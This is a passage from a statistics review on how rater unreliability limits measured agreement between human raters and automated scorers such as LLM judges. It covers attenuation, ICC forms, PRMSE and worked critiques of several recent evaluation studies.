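Raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use, and this does lower consistency. The standard deviations of the orthodontists' accuracy ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.78. Even if the raters at those two extremes had ranked the answers identically, their ICC(3,1) could not have exceeded 0.44. A mean Pearson correlation well above ICC(3,1) is a sign of this problem.

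When labels are yes or no, raters who differ in strictness have different thresholds for saying yes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether stigma was present and all agreed on 62 per cent of items. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of them, and full agreement fell to 39 per cent. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7 per cent of items, compared with 30.0 and 24.7 per cent for the other two.

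Given those rates alone, the new annotator could agree with one colleague on at most 63 per cent of items and with the other on at most 58 per cent. The published coefficients imply that they agreed on about 54 or 55 per cent, compared with about 42 or 43 per cent expected by chance. A lower threshold for stigma therefore explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

### Vague instructions and untrained raters

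The new annotator may have had a lower threshold because nobody had decided what counts as stigma. A vague rubric can cause several of the problems above at once. It produces interaction if each rater settles on their own reading of "personal" or "patient-centred", and momentary error if raters waver between readings.

In the orthodontic pilot, the raters' averages differed most for personalisation and patient-centredness, by 1.71 and 1.64 points. After a meeting, the researchers added concrete signs to the rubric, such as whether an answer mentions the patient's upcoming wedding. In the main study, ICC(2,3) for these qualities was 0.45, or about 0.55 after the adjustment for strictness. Ozcan and Allaf do not report pilot coefficients for them separately, so it is unclear how much the new wording helped.

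A better comparison uses the same targets before and after training. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that expert agreement on SummEval, a set of ratings of machine-written summaries, rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. An increase like this shows that the low value was not a fixed limit on agreement. It doesn't show that the later scores are more valid, because raters can also agree by deferring to one another. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may misread ambiguous instructions in the same way.

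Asking raters to explain some of their scores helps to distinguish a vague rubric from a difference of taste. If raters give different definitions of the quality they are scoring, the problem is in the rubric. If they accept the same definition and still prefer different targets, they more likely differ in taste.

### Too few targets

A small sample of targets can produce a low estimate even when the true reliability is adequate. Programs that use maximum likelihood report exactly zero where the usual formula would give a negative ICC, which can make the estimate look more definite than it is.

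A study can produce an ICC estimate of zero even when the true value is above zero. Erosheva and colleagues illustrate this with variances from the 55 best AIBS proposals, which imply a true ICC(1,1) of about 0.04. With three reviewers per proposal, about a third of such studies would produce an estimate of zero. That error matters little because 0.04 is already close to zero. If the true value were 0.2, only about one in a hundred studies with 55 proposals would produce an estimate of zero, but the risk would be much higher with ten proposals.

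### From cause to check

A low coefficient can have several causes in the same study, as it probably did for the orthodontists' accuracy scores, so evidence for one cause does not rule out the others.

| Cause | Check | Consequence if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar targets | Compare the size of the noise with that in a more varied set, or add some clearly good and bad targets | The raters may be careful, but their scores cannot rank these targets well |
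| Momentary error | Have raters rescore a random sample of targets: they contradict themselves | A single score is partly an accident, and the rater might reverse it |
| Settled differences of taste | Use the same retest: raters match themselves but not one another | The ranking depends on who is on the panel, and the mean conceals real differences of opinion |
| Strictness | Compare the raters' averages, and ICC(2,1) with ICC(3,1) | Pass marks are unfair if raters differ between targets, but rankings by one full panel are unaffected |
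| Different use of the scale | Compare the raters' standard deviations, and ICC(3,1) with the mean correlation | Raters who spread their scores widely have the most influence on the mean |
| Vague rubric or untrained raters | Ask for reasons, and compare scores for the same targets before and after training | Raters may be scoring different qualities under one name |
| Too few targets | Look at the confidence interval | The true reliability may be much higher or lower than the estimate |

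## How rater error limits measured agreement with an automated scorer

Developers usually check an automated scorer by correlating its scores with a human reference rating, often the mean over several raters. If the reference is noisy, even a scorer that gives every target its exact true score will not match it. A low correlation can therefore come from the scorer, the raters or both.

### Attenuation

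Suppose the reference rating Y is a target's true score T plus an error, and the scorer gives the same target a score X. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the scorer's scores, X covaries with Y only through T, so the covariance of X and Y equals the covariance of X and T. Dividing by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

r(X,Y) = r(X,T) × SD(T) ÷ SD(Y)

The reliability of the reference is the variance of T divided by the variance of Y, so the last ratio is the square root of the reliability:

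observed correlation = true-score correlation × √(reliability of the reference)

The true-score correlation, r(X,T), measures how closely the scorer follows the average opinion of all the raters who might have taken part. If it is 0.9, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 when the reference has a reliability of 0.8, and about 0.40 when the reliability is 0.2. Charles Spearman described this reduction, called attenuation, in 1904.

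The reliability must be that of the reference scores the study used. If each reference score is the mean from a panel that scored every target, the right coefficient is ICC(3,k). If the raters differed from target to target, a form such as ICC(1,k) is needed.

When both variables contain error, as in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, the formula multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For an automated scorer, it is better to use only the reliability of the reference ratings, because random variation in the scorer's output is a fault that its users will experience.

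Rating more targets does not reduce attenuation. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) show this in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* for psychological tests of self-control, where each person's score is an average over noisy trials. In their example, 200 people's true scores on two tests correlate at 0.78, but their observed scores correlate at 0.33. Testing more people would only estimate the attenuated correlation more precisely, while more trials per person would bring it closer to 0.78. Raters take the place of trials in a rating study, so reducing attenuation there requires more raters per target.

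### Uto's two ceilings

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, used attenuation to calculate the highest correlation an automated essay scorer could reach with the reference scores. A perfect scorer has a true-score correlation of 1, so its observed correlation is the square root of the reference scores' reliability. Uto calls this the theoretical ceiling. *SCRIBE* uses the same quantity, √ICC(1,n), as its limit for models of word meaning.

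Uto's second value is for a scorer that makes errors as large as one human rater's. Such a scorer has a true-score correlation equal to the square root of single-rater reliability, so the human-like ceiling is

√(single-rater reliability × reliability of the reference)

The correlation between two individual raters equals the single-rater reliability. This is lower than both ceilings when the reference is a mean, because both raters' scores contain one person's full error. A perfect scorer has no error, and averaging removes some of the error from the reference.

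Essay-scoring studies usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. QWK approximately equals the correlation multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the two sets of scores differ in mean or spread. The ceilings therefore apply to QWK too if the scorer's mean and spread match the reference's. Two human raters often differ in strictness, which lowers their QWK below their correlation.

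To test the formulas, Uto simulated 1,000 essays with true scores from 0 to 10. Two raters scored each essay with random error, and the reference was their rounded mean. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Standard deviation of rater error | QWK of the true scores with the reference | Estimated theoretical ceiling | Estimated human-like ceiling | QWK between the two raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
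| 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.985 |
| 0.50 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| 1.00 | 0.961 | 0.972 | 0.919 | 0.895 |
| 2.00 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.749 | 0.683 |
| 3.00 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.563 | 0.482 |

At every noise level, the estimated ceiling is within about 0.01 of the agreement achieved by the true scores. As noise increases, agreement between the raters falls much faster than the ceiling. At the highest noise level it is 0.48, while a perfect scorer still reaches 0.80.

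Uto then calculated the ceilings for two public essay collections. ASAP has essays on eight prompts, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored on six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. Two people scored each essay. Uto trained a scorer based on BERT, an older language model, and took results for two stronger scorers, NPCR for ASAP and MTAA for ELLIPSE, from earlier papers.

| Average QWK | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
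|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ceiling | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Human-like ceiling | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Two human raters | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT scorer | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger scorer (NPCR or MTAA) | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The BERT scorer agreed with human scores more closely than human raters agreed with each other on five of the eight ASAP prompts and five of the six ELLIPSE traits. It passed the human-like ceiling on only three prompts and none of the traits. MTAA passed that ceiling on all six traits, and NPCR passed it on five of the eight prompts, but these comparisons are approximate because the earlier papers on those two models used slightly different scores or splits of the data.

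The choice of benchmark matters most for ELLIPSE, where the raters agree less. The BERT scorer's correlation with the reference is 0.57, which implies a true-score correlation of about 0.70, compared with about 0.71 for one human rater. The scorer is therefore roughly as good as one person, and there is plenty of room for improvement. A developer who treated 0.50 as the limit would see the scorer at 0.54 and wrongly conclude that it could not be improved.

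### When one rater's reliability is 0.2

The raters in both collections are far more reliable than those in many studies of subjective judgement. If single-rater reliability is 0.2, the ceilings are much lower and further apart:

| Reference rating | Reliability of the reference | Correlation of a perfect scorer | Correlation of a scorer as good as one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
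| Mean of two | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Mean of five | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Mean of ten | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

Two human raters correlate at 0.20 here, but a perfect scorer would correlate at 0.45 with one rater and at 0.75 with the mean of five. An automated scorer can therefore exceed human-human agreement, although many papers treat that agreement as a ceiling. A scorer that correlates at 0.20 with one rater is only as accurate as an average rater, whose scores correlate at 0.45 with the true scores.

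Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) demonstrated this with a trained model in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. They simulated two annotators who answered yes or no at random, with a probability that depended on one measurable feature of each item. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these answers and compared it with both annotators on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them averaged about 0.35.

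The model did better because it had learned which answer was more likely for each item and always gave that one, whereas each annotator sometimes gave the less likely answer. The model can do this only if it has the relevant information. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues let the annotators use a second feature that the model did not have. If that feature affected the answers enough, the model agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other.

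With a very large panel of raters, researchers can check the human-like ceiling directly. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used about 80 trained raters' scores of 140 recordings of people speaking English, mostly as a second language. For fluency, reliability was 0.979 for the panel's mean score and 0.37 for a single rater's. Uto's formula gives a correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the panel, and the measured average was 0.62. The correlation between two raters was only about 0.40.

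Uehara's automated scorer, which combines measures of speech timing with a language model's judgement, correlated at 0.82 with the panel's mean on 130 of the recordings. The attenuation formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.50 with a single rater. The same scorer could therefore look good or mediocre depending on how many raters' scores are averaged for the comparison.

When a scorer is compared with a human rater, the reference should also exclude that rater's own rating. With five raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.2, one rater correlates at 0.60 with the mean of all five, but at only 0.32 with the mean of the other four. Nearly half of the higher value comes from the rater's errors appearing on both sides of the comparison. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares each rater with the consensus of the others, and reports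 the result separately from a ceiling based on ICC(1,k), which measures the reliability of the whole group's mean.

### Ratings of how safe streets feel

Single-rater reliability was below 0.2 in a field study of street photographs. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes a photograph in words and predicts from the description how risky the street would feel to a pedestrian. To test it in Huddersfield, in northern England, they collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs on a five-point scale.

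The paper estimates reliability by splitting each photograph's raters at random into two groups and correlating the groups' mean ratings. The average correlation over 2,000 random splits was 0.356, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of raters. A perfect system would therefore correlate with the mean ratings at about 0.72, the square root of 0.525. The paper prints this square root as 0.737.

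The system's predictions correlated at 0.262 with the mean ratings, which implies a true-score correlation of about 0.36. They correlated at only 0.125 with individual ratings. Most of the difference is due to attenuation. Parkinson and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.138, and with that value the attenuation formula predicts a correlation of 0.13.

The reliability of a single rating is hard to estimate because the number of ratings per photograph varied from 5 to about 65. The harmonic mean of these counts, which ten Hove and colleagues recommend for such designs, is between 5 and 6 and gives a reliability of about 0.16.

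Rater disagreement explains part of the weak result, but the system accounts for more of it. Its correlation with perfectly reliable ratings would still have been only 0.36.

Parkinson and colleagues also tested a second system, which had scored 44 per cent higher on the labelled photographs used for development. In the field, its correlation was 0.250, almost the same as the first system's. The two systems' predictions correlated at only 0.155 with each other. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that something outside the systems, such as noise in the ratings, may limit both.

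Rater noise is a poor explanation for the similar results. It shrinks both correlations by the same proportion, so a better system would still score higher than a worse one. Both systems are also far below 0.72. If both were nearly perfect predictors, they would agree closely with each other. But the published correlations imply that an equally weighted average of the two would correlate at about 0.34 with the ratings, better than either alone. The systems seem to capture different parts of what makes a street feel safe.

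### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that each target has one true score and that raters' errors are unrelated to one another and to the scorer's errors, but any of these assumptions can be false.

Suppose researchers want to measure the quality of essays, but every rater also likes long ones. Quality accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in ratings, the shared liking for length for another 10 per cent, and independent noise for the rest. Single-rater reliability is 0.2, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.75 for the correlation with the mean of five raters. A scorer that measured quality perfectly and gave no weight to length would reach only 0.53. One that weighted length as the raters do could reach 0.75, so the biased scorer would appear better. Uto warns that shared biases can make the real ceiling lower than the calculated one.

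Errors that the scorer shares with the raters instead raise the observed correlation. This can happen when the scorer has learned from the same people who supply the reference, because it may have learned their particular preferences as well as the average opinion.

When raters have stable differences in taste, a single true score describes their opinions poorly. In the invented study from the previous section, targets account for 10 per cent of the variance, stable personal preferences for 80 per cent and momentary error for 10 per cent. A scorer that gives each target the same score for every rater can correlate with one rater at no more than 0.32, which it reaches by predicting the average opinion perfectly. A scorer that learned that rater's own tastes could reach 0.95.

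Uto's human-like ceiling also assumes that raters are equally accurate. In Uehara's data, raters' correlations with the panel have an average of 0.62 but a median of 0.73, because a minority of poor raters pull the average down. A scorer could therefore pass 0.62 without outperforming most of the panel, but Uehara's scorer agreed with the consensus better than 81 per cent of the raters did.

Shared errors among automated scorers can be hard to tell apart from unreliable human scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two language models used as judges with average human scores. The judges correlated at 0.275 and 0.340 with the human scores but at 0.531 with each other. The judges may share errors, or the human scores may be noisy, which would lower the first two correlations but not the third.

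These correlations limit the second explanation. If the judges' scores had only the true score in common, their correlation with each other would be the product of their true-score correlations. For that product to equal 0.531, the reliability of the average human scores would have to be 0.275 × 0.340 ÷ 0.531, or 0.18. If the human averages are more reliable than that, the judges must share some errors.

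### Correcting for attenuation

Rearranging the attenuation formula gives an estimate of how well a scorer follows the true scores:

estimated true-score correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the reference)

When the reference is one rater's score, the correlation between two raters can serve as that score's reliability. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) give the formula in this form in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*.

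The correction lets readers compare scorers whose references differ in reliability. It doesn't change the order of scorers tested against the same reference, because it divides all their correlations by the same number. It also makes results look better, so Parkinson and colleagues also report the uncorrected correlation, the ceiling and how they estimated it.

### Proportional reduction in mean squared error

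Unlike a correlation, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) counts constant differences between automated and human scores, while still allowing for rater error:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between automated and true scores ÷ variance of the true scores)

The value is 1 if the scorer predicts every true score exactly, 0 if it does no better than giving every target the average score, and negative if it does worse than that.

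Nobody can observe the true scores, but two ratings of at least some targets are enough to estimate both quantities in the formula. Suppose that single ratings have a variance of 1.0 and the squared difference between two ratings of the same target averages 1.6. Half of that, 0.8, is the error variance, so the variance of the true scores is 0.2. If the mean squared difference between the automated scores and single ratings is 0.9, subtracting the error variance gives a mean squared difference of 0.1 between the automated scores and the true scores. PRMSE is then 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. Without the adjustment, the corresponding measure, R², would be 1 − 0.9 ÷ 1.0, or 0.1.

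In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested this on simulated data with known true scores. They created 10,000 responses with scores from 1 to 6, along with 200 human raters and 25 automated scorers of varying quality. The raters were in four groups, where the average correlation between raters was 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. They then compared one good scorer with 50 pairs of raters from each group, using the mean of each pair's scores as the reference.

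| Measure | Lowest agreement between raters | Highest agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between raters | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Scorer's correlation with the pair's mean | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| R² | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The automated scores were identical throughout, so only the raters' noise caused these differences. The attenuation formula predicts both correlations almost exactly from the scorer's true-score correlation of 0.91. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 across the groups, close to the correct value of 0.80.

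Comparing human-scorer agreement with human-human agreement did not solve the problem. For this one scorer, the human-human correlation minus the human-scorer correlation ranged from −0.05 to −0.30. When Loukina and colleagues assigned different pairs of raters to different scorers, this measure ranked some almost perfect scorers below mediocre ones, while PRMSE ranked the scorers correctly.

PRMSE equals the squared true-score correlation minus penalties for differences in mean and spread. Casabianca and colleagues illustrate the penalty for a difference in mean with a writing question from an English test. Its automated scores had an estimated true-score correlation of 0.993 and a PRMSE of 0.986. Shifting the scores until their mean was 0.57 true-score standard deviations from the human mean left the correlation unchanged but lowered PRMSE to 0.661.

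They tentatively suggest 0.70 as a minimum PRMSE for using automated scores without other supporting evidence. On a shortened test of 16 questions, agreement with the proficiency levels from human scoring fell from 98.8 to 90.0 per cent when enough noise was added to lower this one question's PRMSE to 0.46. However, the suggestion is based on a single question, and longer tests were less affected.

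### Corrections at low reliability

Both methods divide by a quantity that is close to zero when reliability is low, so a small error in estimating it can change the result enormously. An observed correlation of 0.30 gives these corrected values:

| Estimated reliability of the reference | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 1.34 |
| 0.02 | 2.12 |

The last two values are impossible for a correlation, yet all four reliability estimates could plausibly come from the same kind of study. If 100 targets and three raters give an ICC(3,1) of 0.15, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.28. The corrected correlation could then be anything from 0.57 to an impossible 1.7, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.30. If the reliability estimate is zero or negative, the corrected value is undefined.

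Rouder and colleagues found this instability in simulations with settings typical of self-control tests. The true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10 per cent were above 1. Cutting off values at 1 removes the impossible values, but the remaining estimates are just as imprecise.

Confidence intervals for corrected correlations should include the uncertainty in the reliability estimate. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, points out that the usual interval treats reliability as known, which makes it too narrow, and derives a wider one. When only the reference needs correcting, Moss's formula becomes

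(relative error of the corrected correlation)² = (relative error of the observed correlation)² + ¼ × (relative error of the reliability)²

where relative error is the standard error divided by the estimate. In the example with 100 targets, the corrected value of 0.77 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to well above 1. Such an interval hardly narrows down the scorer's quality. Even this may be optimistic, because the formula is an approximation and Moss's simulations did not include reliabilities below 0.60.

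PRMSE has the same weakness. When Loukina and colleagues used only 100 responses with two ratings each, some values for the least reliable raters were around 1.6. They recommend at least 1,000 such responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. The range of PRMSE values in their simulations shows why:

| Responses with two ratings | Range of PRMSE when raters correlate at 0.40 | Range when they correlate at 0.80 |
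|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Even their least reliable raters correlated at 0.40. If raters correlate at 0.20, it takes about 3,600 double-rated responses to estimate the true-score variance with the same relative precision as 1,000 give at 0.40. Few studies of subjective judgements are that large, so a PRMSE from a typical study with reliability below 0.2 is close to meaningless.

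### Telling two scorers apart

Low reliability also makes it harder to tell which of two scorers is better. Suppose their true-score correlations are 0.9 and 0.5. If the reference ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlations will be about 0.80 and 0.45. If the reliability is 0.2, they will be about 0.40 and 0.22, and chance could easily hide or reverse this smaller gap.

The number of targets needed to detect the gap follows from the Fisher transformation, z = arctanh(r), which gives correlations a nearly constant standard error. If each scorer rates a separate sample of targets, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when each sample has

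n = 2 × [2.80 ÷ (z₁ − z₂)]² + 3

targets, where z₁ and z₂ are the transformed observed correlations. The results for two pairs of scorers are:

| Reliability of the reference | Targets per scorer, true-score correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 | Targets per scorer, true-score correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 40 | about 350 |
| 0.5 | about 110 | about 1,300 |
| 0.2 | about 400 | about 5,700 |
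| 0.1 | about 890 | about 13,500 |

Distinguishing an excellent scorer from a mediocre one takes about ten times as many targets at a reliability of 0.2 as at 0.8. For two good scorers, the number rises from hundreds to thousands. A larger sample can make up for the lost statistical power, as *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes, but the observed correlations stay just as low. Correcting for attenuation doesn't restore power, because it increases the difference and its standard error proportionally.

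Testing both scorers on the same targets usually helps, because the same rating errors affect both correlations and partly cancel out when the two are compared. In the example with true-score correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, at a reliability of 0.2, about 235 shared targets would be enough if the two scorers' errors are unrelated, compared with 400 for each scorer on separate targets. The saving is larger when the scorers agree more closely with each other.

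Parkinson and colleagues tested both systems on the same 494 photographs, but this made the comparison only slightly more precise because the systems' predictions had little in common. The two correlations differed by 0.012 (p = 0.84). The standard error of the difference was about 0.06, so the true-score correlations would have had to differ by about 0.23 for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference. The test could therefore have missed a noticeable advantage for one system.

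## Studies that compare automated scorers with unreliable raters

Papers that test a language model as a judge often report how well the human raters agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with the humans. Researchers draw very different conclusions from these two numbers, and the attenuation formulas can be used to check those conclusions against the published results. The checks below use the average correlation between pairs of raters as the reliability of one rater, which is approximately right if the raters' scores have about the same spread.

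### Human agreement as a ceiling

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied how a chatbot's advertised ability affects people's opinion of it. The 162 participants each used a chatbot to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a job and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored what they produced. To check those scores, three people rated 54 submissions for each task. The last two columns below are calculated from the published correlations between raters:

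| Task | Two human raters | Judge and mean of three raters | Perfect scorer and mean of three | Scorer as good as one rater and mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Morabito and colleagues call human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on rubrics this subjective", but their own result for pictures is well above it. Over the three tasks, the judge averages 0.301 and the raters average 0.298, so Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. However, the judge was compared with the mean of three ratings, which is an easier comparison. A person as good as these raters would average about 0.40 on the same comparison.

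They also attribute the low correlations for messages and acronyms to the subjectivity of the tasks, not to the judge. The raters did agree less on those tasks, but the difference is too small to explain the low correlations. For pictures, the judge's estimated true-score correlation is 0.71. If it had judged the other two tasks equally well, its correlations with the human means would have been about 0.52 and 0.49. With 54 submissions, the 95 per cent intervals for the observed correlations run from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the judge was probably worse at these tasks, although it might still have been as good as a single rater.

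This matters for the study's main finding, that the quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the chatbot changed. The study measured quality by the judge's score, averaged over the three tasks. If that score tracks human opinion poorly on two of them, it would be a poor predictor of people's reactions even if quality mattered to them. The scores do reflect some real differences, since they were higher for messages and acronyms made with more capable models. But the judge may have consistently given higher scores for qualities that the human raters cared less about.

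Morabito and colleagues also warn that the judge's scores are more trustworthy for Claude models (correlation with the raters of 0.483) than for GPT models (0.179). Each correlation comes from 27 submissions, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four or five.

Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from an ICC in *MedSkillAudit*. They built an automated audit for "skills", packages of instructions and code that AI agents use for tasks such as medical research. Two experts scored 75 skills from 0 to 100. ICC(2,1) was 0.300 between the experts and 0.449 between the audit and the experts' mean. Hou and colleagues call the ICC between the experts a "realistic reference ceiling" and treat a system that reaches or exceeds it as a credible substitute for an expert in a first check.

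The audit's correlation with the mean of two experts can be at most about 0.68. A third expert like the first two would have an expected ICC(2,1) of about 0.36 with that mean, which reduces the audit's lead from 0.15 to 0.09. Even this smaller lead is uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the experts' ICC runs from 0.08 to 0.49, so the third expert's expected ICC with the mean could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.56.

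The experts also decided, on a four-level scale, whether each skill was ready for release. On these decisions, unlike on the scores, the experts agreed with each other more than the audit agreed with their consensus, with weighted kappas of 0.270 and 0.215. It is hard to know how much rating noise this consensus removed, because it was not an average, and the more cautious decision stood when the experts differed by more than one level. An institution that used the audit to approve skills would care more about the release decisions than about the scores.

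The expert ICC treats "Expert 1" as one rater, but two people gave those ratings. One rated the first 45 skills and a colleague rated the other 30. If they differed in strictness, the two-way formula would include part of that difference in the residual.

For the 15 skills that help with academic writing, the audit's ICC with the experts was −0.567. The experts disagreed about the release level of every one of these skills, so their scores may have been very unreliable. But rater noise only weakens a correlation and can't reverse its sign. Hou and colleagues think the audit penalised careful, hedged prose as a sign of AI writing, while the experts considered it good scientific style. This could plausibly explain a real reversal, but with only 15 skills the interval runs from −0.89 to −0.04, and this was the most extreme result of five categories.

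### The mismatched reference

A comparison has a mismatched reference when it sets the scorer against the mean of a panel but sets each human rater against one other person. The panel's mean contains less noise, so it gives higher correlations to anything that follows the true scores. Moving from one rater's score to the mean of k raters multiplies the scorer's expected correlation by

√(k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁])

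where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater. The multiplier is largest when reliability is low:

| Raters in the panel | Multiplier if ρ₁ = 0.2 | Multiplier if ρ₁ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.11 |

If a scorer is compared with the average of 16 raters, while the raters are compared with each other in pairs, and single-rater reliability is 0.2, a scorer exactly as accurate as one person would seem to agree with people twice as well as they agree with each other. This difference in comparisons hardly matters when the raters are reliable.

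In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), sixteen managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, rated ten AI-written business recommendations from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean scores, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158. The paper concludes that the judge's scores match the managers' combined opinion more closely than individual managers' scores match each other.

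That is true of the average pair of managers but not of every pair, since the correlations between two managers went as high as 0.88. The comparison is also mismatched, because the judge's 0.72 is a correlation with a panel's mean, while the managers' 0.16 is a correlation between two individuals. Using the panel's mean multiplies the correlation by about 2.18 here, so the judge's expected correlation with one manager is about 0.33. The judge still does better than a typical manager, by 0.33 to 0.16 when compared with one manager, or 0.72 to 0.34 when compared with a panel's mean.

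Sampling error makes the lead less certain than it looks. The 0.715 comes from 40 pairs of scores, four for each recommendation, and scores for the same recommendation are unlikely to be independent. If all 40 pairs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be about 0.52 to 0.84. If the four pairs for each recommendation gave no more information than one, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.93, which includes the 0.34 expected of a manager.

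The managers' low agreement may also come partly from restricted range. Their average ratings for the four qualities were all between 4.45 and 4.66, which left little room to distinguish between recommendations. The judge was much stricter, with an overall average of 3.53 against the managers' 4.58. Only 57.5 per cent of its scores were within one point of the managers' mean, which Ozturk Birim and colleagues consider acceptable. A scorer that gave everything 4.6 would probably have done better on that measure. The judge may be useful for comparing recommendations, as the paper goes on to do, but its scores can't replace a manager's on the original scale.

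### Comparing scorers and people with the same reference

Researchers can avoid the mismatch by holding out one rater and comparing both that rater and the automated scorer with the mean of the other raters. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* with 1,182 AI-written answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five language models rated each answer on three qualities. "Task quality", whether the answer met the stated requirements, is the easiest to verify.

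For task quality, the average correlation was 0.474 between two people and 0.418 between a judge and one person. When Mukherjee and colleagues instead compared the judges with the mean of all three people, the correlation rose to 0.519, as the multiplier predicts (√(3 ÷ 1.948) × 0.418 = 0.519). The judges then seemed to agree with people better than people agreed with each other, but Mukherjee and colleagues call this ordering an artefact.

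The paper reports the matched comparisons as angles, where the cosine of the angle is the correlation. Converted back, they are approximately:

| Quality | Two people | Judge and one person | Held-out person and mean of two | Judge and mean of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

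The automated judges do worse than people on every quality, though only slightly on task quality. Both matched pairs of columns show this. Comparing the second and last columns, which are not matched, would have hidden the judges' disadvantage on task quality.

Two automated judges correlate at 0.356 on linguistic acceptability, almost the same as two people, but this doesn't mean that they are as good as people. Each judge's estimated correlation with the true scores is only 0.35, so if the judges shared nothing else, they would correlate with each other at about 0.12. About two-thirds of their agreement must therefore come from something that human raters don't share. Averaging many such judges would remove their separate errors and could raise the correlation with the true scores to about 0.58, but no higher, because the shared errors would remain.

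*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators obey prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". Software that detects objects, colours and positions decides whether each image is correct. Three people checked each of 600 images. The researchers score the software against the majority of all three people, but each person against the majority of the other two. They note that the software's reference is therefore less noisy, but do not correct for the difference.

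| Measure | Detection software | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, for whether the whole image is correct | 0.720 | 0.656 |
| Kendall's tau, for the share of requirements met | 0.651 | 0.711 |

If kappa behaves like a correlation, using three people as the reference instead of two would raise the human value from 0.656 to about 0.69. The software would then lead by about 0.03, which is too small a difference to establish with 600 images. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, gives clearer evidence because people score higher than the software on it, even though they are compared with a noisier reference. The software therefore seems to be about as good as a person at deciding whether an image passes, and somewhat worse at judging how much of it is correct.

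### A good match to the panel, with a biased comparison

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) compares an automated scorer and individual human raters against nearly the same reference. Some image generators write a passage of reasoning before they draw, and the paper replaces that passage with other text to test which parts help. A vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 2 for how well it shows the intended subject, and four people also scored 168 of the images. The vision-language model's scores had a correlation of 0.698 with the mean of all four people's scores. Each person's scores had a correlation of between 0.587 and 0.657 with the mean of the other three.

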